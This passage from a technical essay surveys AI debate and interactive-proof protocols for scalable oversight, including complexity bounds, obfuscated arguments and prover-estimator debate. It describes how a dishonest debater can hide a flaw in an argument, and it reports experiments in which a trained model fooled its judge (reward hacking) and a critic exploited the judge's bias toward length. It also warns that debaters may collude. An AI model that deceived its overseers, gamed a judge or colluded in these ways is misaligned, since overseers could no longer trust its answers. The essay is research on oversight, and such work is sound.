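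These arguments long predate AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied imaginary machines whose computations branch. At an "existential" step the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and at a "universal" step it accepts only if all of them do. Alice's moves correspond to existential steps and Bob's to universal ones. The paper proves that the problems these machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

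They also showed that machines with a fixed number k of alternating blocks correspond to level k of the polynomial hierarchy. In debate, a judge who hears no statements can therefore decide problems in P, and one who hears a single statement from Alice can decide problems in NP. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide problems in the second level of the hierarchy, and each further statement adds a level.

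Debates about the infusion-pump program from the previous section vary in length depending on the claim. If Alice claims that the program is safe on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, Bob can contest this in one statement by naming an unsafe input. If she claims that no shorter program is safe, Bob names a shorter program and she must reply with an input on which it fails. If she claims to know exactly how many inputs are unsafe, the debate takes about 100 rounds. She says how many of the unsafe inputs begin with 0 and how many with 1, Bob picks the group she has miscounted, and they repeat this with each following bit until one input is left for the judge to test. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

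### What is left of debate if P = NP

The PSPACE theorem does not rest on any unproved assumption, so it holds in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. But whether the judge needs the debate at all depends on which world we live in.

If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses, and a judge working in polynomial time can answer alone any question that a debate with a fixed number of rounds could settle. As with circuit minimisation, the judge can remove the rounds one at a time, starting with the last, by working out whether the debater whose turn it is has a winning statement.

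Removing rounds from a debate can be impractical even if it takes only polynomial time. If the algorithm for NP problems takes n² steps, removing two rounds may take n⁴ steps, and removing ten may take n¹⁰²⁴, so a judge would probably still prefer to hear the debate.

The argument fails when the number of rounds increases with the size of the question, because the exponent then increases too and the total time is no longer polynomial. Nobody knows whether P = NP would imply P = PSPACE. Theorists have constructed oracles that make P equal to NP but leave PSPACE larger, so a proof would need techniques that do not work for every oracle. In Algorithmica, an overseer could estimate the number of unsafe inputs to the pump program without help, but might still need a debate to learn the exact number. If P = PSPACE, the overseer would not need a debate for that either.

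We probably do not live in Algorithmica, the hypothetical world where P = NP. In late November 2026, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it slightly after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

If P ≠ NP, a judge can benefit from a single AI that supplies certificates, but a second AI might add nothing. Krötzsch (2017), in *Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture slides, states that if one level of the polynomial hierarchy equals the next, all the higher levels equal it too. If NP = coNP, for example, the whole hierarchy equals NP, and one AI could give the judge a short certificate for anything that a debate of fixed length could settle. As far as anyone knows, NP could equal coNP even in Cryptomania. So unless we live in Algorithmica, knowing which world we live in would not tell us how much an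 opponent adds to a debate of fixed length.

### How much the judge has to read

Even an efficient judge may be too slow if it is a person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read.

Let f be a function that maps every n-bit input x to 0 or 1. One debater argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1. The judge reads individual bits of the input and the debate transcript, and can choose each bit based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for an honest debater to always be able to secure the correct verdict, whatever the opponent does. The transcript can be any length.

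Suppose f is 1 if a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Without help, the judge would have to read the entire string, because any bit could change the answer. A circuit can compute f with 999,999 gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the value of every gate. If the answer is 1, either she has given the last gate the value 1, which concedes the debate, or she has given some gate a value that does not follow from its two inputs. In the second case, Bob points to that gate, and the judge reads his 20-bit pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

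The same method, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, shows that for any function with a circuit of s gates

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

For problems that have no small circuit, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have used to pick the winner, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Here s is the size of the judge's circuit, which is polynomial in n, so the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to log n, even for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

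Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this many bits are enough for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

The judge cannot do much better, because if f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look, and every input bit must be among them. A judge who can toss coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

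The figure of around 20 queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is their lower bound. Their upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates it is 43 queries, which is still very few.

A more serious problem is that cross-examination requires everyone to know the judge's circuit. If the judge is a person, Alice cannot write out the computation that leads to the verdict, and Bob cannot point to a faulty gate in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose inner workings are unknown, such as large language models, among their open problems.

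### Six more bits

The upper bound also connects debate to one of the hardest problems in complexity theory, proving that particular functions need large circuits. Suppose someone showed that for some problem in NP the judge has to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits, only six more than the general lower bound. Then

log₂ n + 6 ≤ DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

and so s ≥ 8n. Every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates.

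That would have been a breakthrough when the paper came out in February 2026. The best lower bounds for specific functions were then about 5n gates for circuits built from AND, OR and NOT, and 3.1n for circuits that could use any two-input gate, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026). In April, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) still described a lower bound of 10n as out of reach for any explicit function in NP.

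An OpenAI model broke these records in November. In a paper about matrix multiplication, it proved the first superlinear lower bound for Boolean circuits, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a related kind of network. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) added a computer-checked proof that the bound also holds for ordinary circuits with two-input gates.

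Proving a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 for debate would therefore no longer set a record for circuit lower bounds. The debate bound is still unproved. Circuit lower bounds do not imply it, because a problem that needs large circuits might still have debates that a judge can settle by reading very little. The six bits would make no practical difference to an overseer.

### Debaters who cannot exist

All these theorems assume that the honest debater can play optimally, which no real system can do in general unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved efficiently. If an efficient program could play every debate of this kind perfectly, running two copies of it against each other and applying the judge's test to the result would solve any PSPACE problem efficiently.

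In the debate about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice has to know the contents of the memory after 2⁹⁹ steps. Simulating the program that far would take her about 20 trillion years at a billion steps per second. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object that the honest strategy in the original proposal may require simulating exponentially many steps.

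A Bob with unlimited computing power could also expose any fault planted in the pump program by trying every input, which a real Bob cannot do if a one-way function hides the trigger.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and wrote that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, and admitted that their argument for this was far from solid. They also wrote that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute.

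The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a game small enough for a computer to play well. A judge was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. They chose pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

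Some of that improvement comes from the format, because the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The honest player still won 74.4% of those games, so a good choice of pixels helped the judge. But the players could search this game thoroughly and had full access to the judge as they searched, and neither would be true of a debate about whether a large codebase is safe.

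When debaters have limited computing power, lying can take much less computation than honesty. A dishonest Alice can invent the contents of the memory at the computation's halfway point, and Bob may have no feasible way to discover which half contains the error. This objection is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Beth Barnes in 2020. Later protocols are designed to overcome it.

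## Debate between AIs with limited computing power

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people played the part of the AIs. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew too little physics to solve them. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, such as evasive answers and ambiguous words, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to defeat most of them. But they found no remedy for the obfuscated arguments problem, which is that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that even a well-informed opponent could not locate.

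### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers had posed as a factoring challenge and that nobody had managed to factor. Suppose the question is whether this number is prime. It isn't, and Bob, the honest debater, can establish this in a moment, because there are fast tests that recognise composite numbers without finding their factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that the number is prime. She supports this with two claims: the number has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. She picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, both claims are equally likely to be true. (She only needs to discuss factors up to the square root, since every composite number has one there.)

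Bob knows that one of the two claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could make Alice split the false claim repeatedly, and after about 1,000 rounds he would have a factor. An opponent who could reliably refute Alice could therefore also factor RSA-2048. If Bob guesses instead, his chance of picking the false claim in all of the first ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

Telling the judge that Alice's argument must have a flaw somewhere doesn't help Bob, because she can say the same about the proof that his primality test works. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other insists contains a mistake, without being able to say where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, but so is nearly every step in Alice's.

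Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would succeed, because Bob could perhaps convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof is much easier than factoring, so that Alice's failure to find one counts against her. The physics debates worried them more, because they could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying and could see no feature that marked such an argument as dishonest.

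They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. If A is true, it is the other way round. She then splits each claim again, using a fresh uncertain statement each time. To defend "A", for example, she picks a statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Exactly one of her four claims is now false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has about a million claims, of which one is false.

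### How hard the flaw must be to find

Barnes and Christiano do not say which of Impagliazzo's worlds contain obfuscated arguments, so the answers below are inferred from theorems already described. In the first case, the judge is an efficient program that both debaters can run. "This argument contains a flaw" is then an NP claim, because anyone who knows where the flaw is can show it to the judge. Even if the argument is a huge tree that Alice unfolds only as the debate proceeds, a short list of choices identifies a single branch, and Bob can confirm the flaw by running a copy of Alice along that branch.

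Alice is an efficient program, so her arguments come from a samplable distribution. If NP is easy on average, as it is in Algorithmica and Heuristica, Bob can find the flaws in nearly all her arguments, given polynomially more time than Alice. In Heuristica, however, he may have to adapt his method to Alice, because every fixed method has hard inputs that an efficient program can produce, as Gutfreund and colleagues showed.

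In Pessiland, Alice can hide a flaw from everyone, including herself. She draws a random instance of one of Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's search problems, which are hard on average although every instance has a solution, and claims that this one has none. Both debaters know that this is false. She then splits her claim into two halves, that no solution begins with 0 and that none begins with 1, and splits later claims the same way on the next bit. If Bob could always choose a false half, he would assemble a solution one bit at a time, but the problem is too hard for that. Likewise, the debaters know that RSA-2048 has a factor, but neither knows what it is.

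In Pessiland, Alice cannot plant a flaw that only she knows, because Bob could recover it just as Gauss recovers the solutions to Professor Grouse's problems. To plant one, she needs a one-way function f, as with the pump program. She computes y = f(w) for a random w, claims that no input gives y, and splits this claim into two, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1.

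But the judge may be a person, whose judgement the debaters cannot run as a program. Theorists model such a judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes time to answer each question. Suppose an argument has a million steps, a person would reject exactly one of them, and the other steps give no clue to which one. Finding it takes about half a million questions on average. A fast algorithm for NP problems would not reduce that number, so with a human judge flaws can stay hidden even if P = NP. A protocol that deals with this problem has to restrict the arguments that the debaters may use, because no assumption about computational hardness would solve it.

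### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* restricts the debaters to arguments short enough to write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a set of instructions for answering the question, some of which call for human judgement. The debate then works like the cross-examination about a circuit's gates, with the steps of the instructions in place of the gates. When a step calls for human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge can ask a person.

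If the instructions take T steps and each question to a person is at most l bits long, the honest debater does O(T log T) work, the judge does O(l log T), and a person answers a constant number of questions. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires and the judge does far less. An honest debater who works within these limits wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

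The judge has to be able to look up single steps in the transcript and question separate copies of the debaters. If the judge reads everything instead, the halving method from the PSPACE theorem still keeps the number of human judgements constant, but the judge's work grows with the memory the task needs.

The same protocol works if Alice has to find a solution herself. She writes it down, and the instructions are then the steps for checking it. This covers every problem whose solutions a person could verify by reading an argument of polynomial length. These problems form a version of NP that allows questions to the human-judgement oracle.

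Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would fail under these rules because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor up to the square root, about 10³⁰⁸ numbers. Bob's primality test takes few enough steps to write out.

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgements as random. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. She and Bob then jointly produce a random number, which neither can rig, and use it to exclude the study with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with what she predicted.

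Alice could change the verdict by shifting each of T predicted probabilities by 1/T, because small errors can add up. The theorem therefore requires the task to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict changes by at most Kδ. The protocol then needs on the order of K² human judgements, and the debaters' work is O(K² T log T). Every task is K-Lipschitz for some K, but K can be as large as T, in which case the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human judgements.

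A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the published protocol, a task with K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step, far more than a few experts could provide. Nobody has tried very hard to reduce this figure, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

These theorems do not assume that any problem is hard, so they hold in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. They do assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that there is a complete argument short enough to write down and simple enough for a human to check. The second assumption excludes much of what makes a capable AI useful. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly 90% confident in an answer but cannot, in a reasonable time, write down an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.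 Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. Barnes and Christiano conclude that efficient debaters can establish only what lies in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins and, as far as anyone knows, is much smaller than PSPACE.

### Estimating instead of objecting

If the whole argument is too long to write, the debaters can explore only part of it. Alice can split her claim into q subclaims, split one of those into q more, and continue for d levels until a person can judge what is left. The full argument has q^d claims at the bottom, but each debate reaches only one of them. In the original proposal, Bob has to say which subclaim is false, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated.

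Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask less of Bob. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. They first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with her.
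2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his earlier one, Alice gains in proportion to the difference, provided that she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses as much.
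4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that. The possible rewards grow by a factor ρ each round.
5. At the bottom, one human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes a subclaim for each, that it contains no factor. Bob is sure that the number is composite, but neither debater knows where the factor is, and it seems equally likely to be in any of the ranges. He says that exactly one subclaim is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's probability is only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that one in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little because she can't find a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong.

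Their main theorem has two parts. Suppose an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she uses, and her argument is ρ-stable, a condition explained below. Then, however Bob plays, her expected payoff is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

On the other hand, for every strategy that Alice might adopt, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff down to at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as one likes. An Alice who often lies therefore earns less than she could by being honest, so training her to earn as much as possible should make her honest on most questions.

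Bob may consult a copy of Alice as he works, and the size of the circuit he needs is on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. The gap between honest and dishonest payoffs also shrinks as ρ^(d+1) grows, and η has to be smaller than the gap. Each debate uses one human judgement, but they estimate that on the order of ρ^d debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. If Bob simply guessed where to look, it would take q^d.

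The proof constructs Bob by repeated correction. He begins by treating all combinations of true and false as equally likely. If Alice's strategy yields a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates. This continues until no such test is left, and a standard result about gradient descent limits the number of corrections. However, every correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could carry out the procedure. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

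The theorem assumes nothing about computational hardness, and it covers planted flaws as well as accidental ones. This is because Bob has access to Alice's strategy, so if she uses her knowledge of a flaw to win rewards, he can learn from what she does. But the guarantee is about Alice's average payoff over many questions, so she might still get away with lying on some of them. The theorem also requires Alice to commit to her strategy before Bob chooses his.

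### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors in the subclaims are correlated.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support a drug, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong, each study has a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26%, and the conclusion is certainly wrong. This is the most efficient way to overturn it, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

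Now suppose only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, so one wrong study among them overturns the majority. If exactly one of the 50, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 2% probability of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ = 50.

An honest Alice can lose the second debate. Bob first claims, falsely, that most studies do not support the drug. When Alice lists her 50 studies, he says that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This is consistent with his first answer, so comparing the two answers does not help her. Whichever study she picks, Bob gives it a 98% chance of being sound. The study is sound, so his estimate is off by only two percentage points, and he is not penalized for his completely wrong first answer.

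An honest Bob would say the same things if Alice had hidden one bad study among the 50 and neither of them knew which one it was. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects Alice's argument in both. Without stability, a true answer may lose, but the limit on what a dishonest Alice can earn still applies. An overseer who wrongly assumes stability gets a less useful AI but, as far as the theorem goes, not a more dishonest one.

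Bob's doubts are correlated because he is sure that exactly one study is wrong, and his trick depends on that correlation. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, joined the paper as authors and corrected the definition so that it limits each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

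Arguments that rest on much independent evidence tend to be stable, but mathematical proofs are not. If a conclusion depends on all 99 steps being right, ρ = 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the AI for computer-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. That seems sensible, though many arguments about whether a codebase or a plan is safe also depend on every part being right, and nobody knows how to state most of those parts formally.

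### Random checks, and a limit on all such protocols

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that. At the end, a person judges a single claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

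In the example with 66 supporting studies, Bob picks one at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of the studies, so he has at least a 17/66 chance of picking one she misreported, even if he has no idea which those are.

The general method uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subclaims such that reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would reverse her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a block. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1, and he makes the total as small as possible. The fractional block sensitivity is this smallest total:

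min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in each block

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. Since the wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, he picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity. In the example, each of the 66 supporting studies has weight 1/17, so the weights add up to 66/17. This matches the earlier number because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

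If an argument has d levels, Bob catches a false answer in a single debate with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and repeating the debate O(ρᵈ log n) times makes it very unlikely that he misses it every time. For example, an argument with three levels, each like the one with 66 supporting studies out of 99, has 970,299 claims at its bottom level. A single debate catches a false answer at least 1.7% of the time, so about 270 debates, with one human judgement each, would catch it 99% of the time.

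The protocol handles the same kind of arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. They hold for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does. The guarantees again require no assumption about hardness, but Alice must be able to find a stable argument and answer the subclaims in it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better in their setting. Suppose every step of an argument has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom are different. Then to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together must consult the human-judgement oracle at least

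(1 − 2ε) ρᵈ

times, even if they can see the whole argument and Alice answers all their questions. In the three-level example with a 1% chance of error, that is 58 times.

This count includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so the bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where a person may judge only one claim but the debaters must work through all 970,299.

The lower bound counts questions, not computing time, so it holds even in Algorithmica. Its crucial assumption is that human judgement is a black box. If the judge were a program whose code Bob could read, the bound would no longer apply, and in Algorithmica or Heuristica he could search for the flaw directly. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the equivalent with a human judge. An AI judge has weights that can be read, but using them to search for the flaw would be a different protocol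 with different proofs. Debate is not the only method that needs stability, since some of the single-AI protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) rely on a similar condition.

### Training real debaters

The recent experiments are better evidence on whether AI systems can meet the conditions of these theorems than on obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The theorem requires Bob to have well-adjusted probabilities and Alice's subclaims to support her claim, and training produced neither. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, his probabilities did not reliably improve, and Alice's subclaims often had little to do with her claim.

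Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their evidence is weak. Their main model had only a billion parameters, and their largest, with eight billion, trained for just 120 iterations. The models failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide a flaw, so the experiment could not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

Google DeepMind used much stronger models and a simpler debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI, Alice, to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. When Alice trained alone, she learned to fool the judge, so her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her rewards kept rising. When Bob criticised each solution before the judge decided, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct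 answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Alice wrote out each solution in full, so the experiment resembles doubly-efficient debate more than the protocols that follow one branch of a huge argument. It mainly tests the assumption that the judge decides correctly once Bob has pointed to a step. This assumption failed in early runs because the judge favoured length, and Bob won almost every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting him to 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the experiment that, even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors.

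*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which only one AI advises the judge, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This fits the theory, in which the outcome depends on the judge getting the last, simplest question right.

All of the debate theorems also assume an honest debater who is trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two AIs that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, and they recommend starting debate training before that happens. Li and colleagues' protocol may be less vulnerable to collusion than the others, because its second AI, Bob, only calculates weights and draws a random number. When each step has few subclaims, or a simple rule such as a majority vote, the overseer could replace Bob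 with a trusted program.

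## Proofs of correct computation from a single AI

Debate uses a second AI because the overseer does not know which part of Alice's argument to question. In the debate about how many inputs make the pump program unsafe, Alice repeatedly splits her count in two, and each time Bob picks the half she has miscounted. Without Bob, the overseer could pick by tossing a coin, but if Alice has miscounted by one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred tosses will almost never lead to that input.

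Interactive proofs solve this problem with algebra. The prover, here Alice, makes a claim, and a weaker verifier, here the overseer, asks random questions about it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the two standard requirements. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. No prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability, even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

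### One round of the sum-check protocol

Consider a tiny pump program that reads three bits, x, y and z, and is unsafe if z is 1 or if x and y are both 1. The polynomial

g(x, y, z) = xy + z − xyz

is 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones, so its values on the eight inputs add up to the number of unsafe inputs, which is 5. Alice can prove this total with the sum-check protocol. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, say 101.

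Alice leaves x open and adds up g over the four settings of y and z. This gives a polynomial in one variable,

s(X) = X + 2

which she sends to the overseer. The overseer checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 3 = 5, picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and computes s(7) = 9. Alice now has to prove that g(7, y, z), added up over the four settings of y and z, is 9. Two more rounds remove y and z in the same way. The overseer then puts the three random numbers into g and checks the last value without her help.

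Suppose Alice claims that the total is 4. She can't send X + 2, because the overseer's check would give 5, so she has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 1. Unless the overseer picks 1, Alice has to prove another false claim. If the overseer picks 7, for example, she has to prove that the remaining sum is 15 when it is 9.

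She escapes detection with probability at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 3/101 overall. For a polynomial with n variables, each of degree at most d, and a prime p, the bound is nd/p, which is negligible when p is large. A lie about a single input changes the polynomial at almost every point, so random questions detect it. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) confirmed the security proof by computer.

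Alice can use the same protocol to prove that a program is safe on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, by proving that the number of unsafe inputs is zero. This is a coNP claim, which may have no short certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an NP certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader must check without asking the author questions. In an interactive proof such as Alice's, the verifier can ask questions. Adi Shamir extended the protocol's method to prove that interactive proofs with an efficient verifier exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

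One AI can therefore prove anything that a debate between unlimited debaters could settle, and this holds in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. But an honest Alice faces the same difficulty as in the original debate proposal. For the 100-bit program, she would have to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values before sending her first message.

### Proofs and arguments

As in debate, practical protocols have to be doubly efficient. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found such a protocol for shallow computations, which a circuit with few layers can carry out. Alice starts with a claim about the circuit's output and uses a sum-check to reduce it to a claim about the layer before. She repeats this layer by layer until the claim is about the input, which the overseer knows.

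For a circuit with S gates in D layers and an input of n bits, the overseer's work is on the order of

σ (n + D · polylog S)

where polylog S is a fixed power of log S, and the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. Alice needs only about log S times as long as the computation itself, according to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014). The protocol suits neural networks, which do an enormous amount of arithmetic in relatively few layers.

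In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a constant-round protocol for computations that take polynomial time but use little memory. Neither result depends on an unproved assumption, so both hold in every world, however capable Alice is.

Proofs like these cannot cover computations that need a lot of memory, for the same reason that debates cannot go beyond PSPACE. For those computations, the overseer can settle for an argument. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines an argument as a protocol that is sound only against efficient provers.

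In 1992, Joe Kilian built very short arguments for every claim in NP. Alice rewrites her certificate in a redundant form that spreads any mistake over many places, so the overseer can detect it by reading a few random symbols. The PCP theorem, which states that such a form exists, is central to all known short arguments, according to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023). Alice sends a short hash of the whole text, and only then learns which symbols the overseer wants to see. She can't make up convenient symbols then unless she can find two texts with the same hash.

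Kilian's arguments therefore assume collision resistance, meaning that no efficient program can find two such texts. Collision resistance implies one-way functions, so the arguments are insecure in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. They may also be insecure in Minicrypt, because nobody knows how to build collision-resistant hashing from one-way functions alone.

A company with millions of users can't hold a conversation with each of them. With the Fiat–Shamir method, Alice instead computes each of the overseer's random questions as a hash of everything sent so far, and anyone can check the finished transcript. The usual security proof treats the hash as a random oracle, a truly random function that everyone can query, but no real hash function is truly random.

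In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this gap can matter by attacking a standard argument based on the 2008 protocol. Whatever hash function the argument uses, someone who can design the circuit can give a valid-looking proof of a false output. For polynomial-time computations, cryptographers can avoid the random-oracle heuristic if learning with errors is hard. But that assumption also implies public-key encryption, so it can hold only in Cryptomania.

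### Auditing secret weights

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's model scores at least 90% on a safety test, but the company won't reveal the model's weights. The company can publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove to the auditor in zero knowledge that the model with those weights reaches that score. Zero knowledge means that some efficient program, called a simulator, can produce transcripts of the conversation between company and auditor without access to the weights, and that no efficient test can distinguish these transcripts from real ones. The auditor therefore learns nothing from the conversation except that the claim is true.

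If one-way functions exist, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. In 1993 Rafail Ostrovsky and Avi Wigderson proved that one-way functions are also necessary for zero-knowledge proofs of any problem that is hard on average. Without one-way functions, everything easy to compute would also be easy to invert. The auditor could then take the conversation so far, find random bits that make the simulator produce it, and run the simulator on those bits to get the prover's next message. This would let the auditor play both parts and see whether the conversation ends in acceptance. The result would distinguish true claims from false ones, so the problem would not be hard on average.

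The commitment needs one-way functions too. Commitments to two different sets of weights must look the same to the auditor but be statistically far apart, or the company could later switch to the other set. By Goldreich's theorem, such pairs exist only if one-way functions do. Commitments that only stop an efficient company from switching also need one-way functions. Without one-way functions, a company that wanted to prove something about its weights would have to show the auditor the weights.

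### What it costs to prove a model's output

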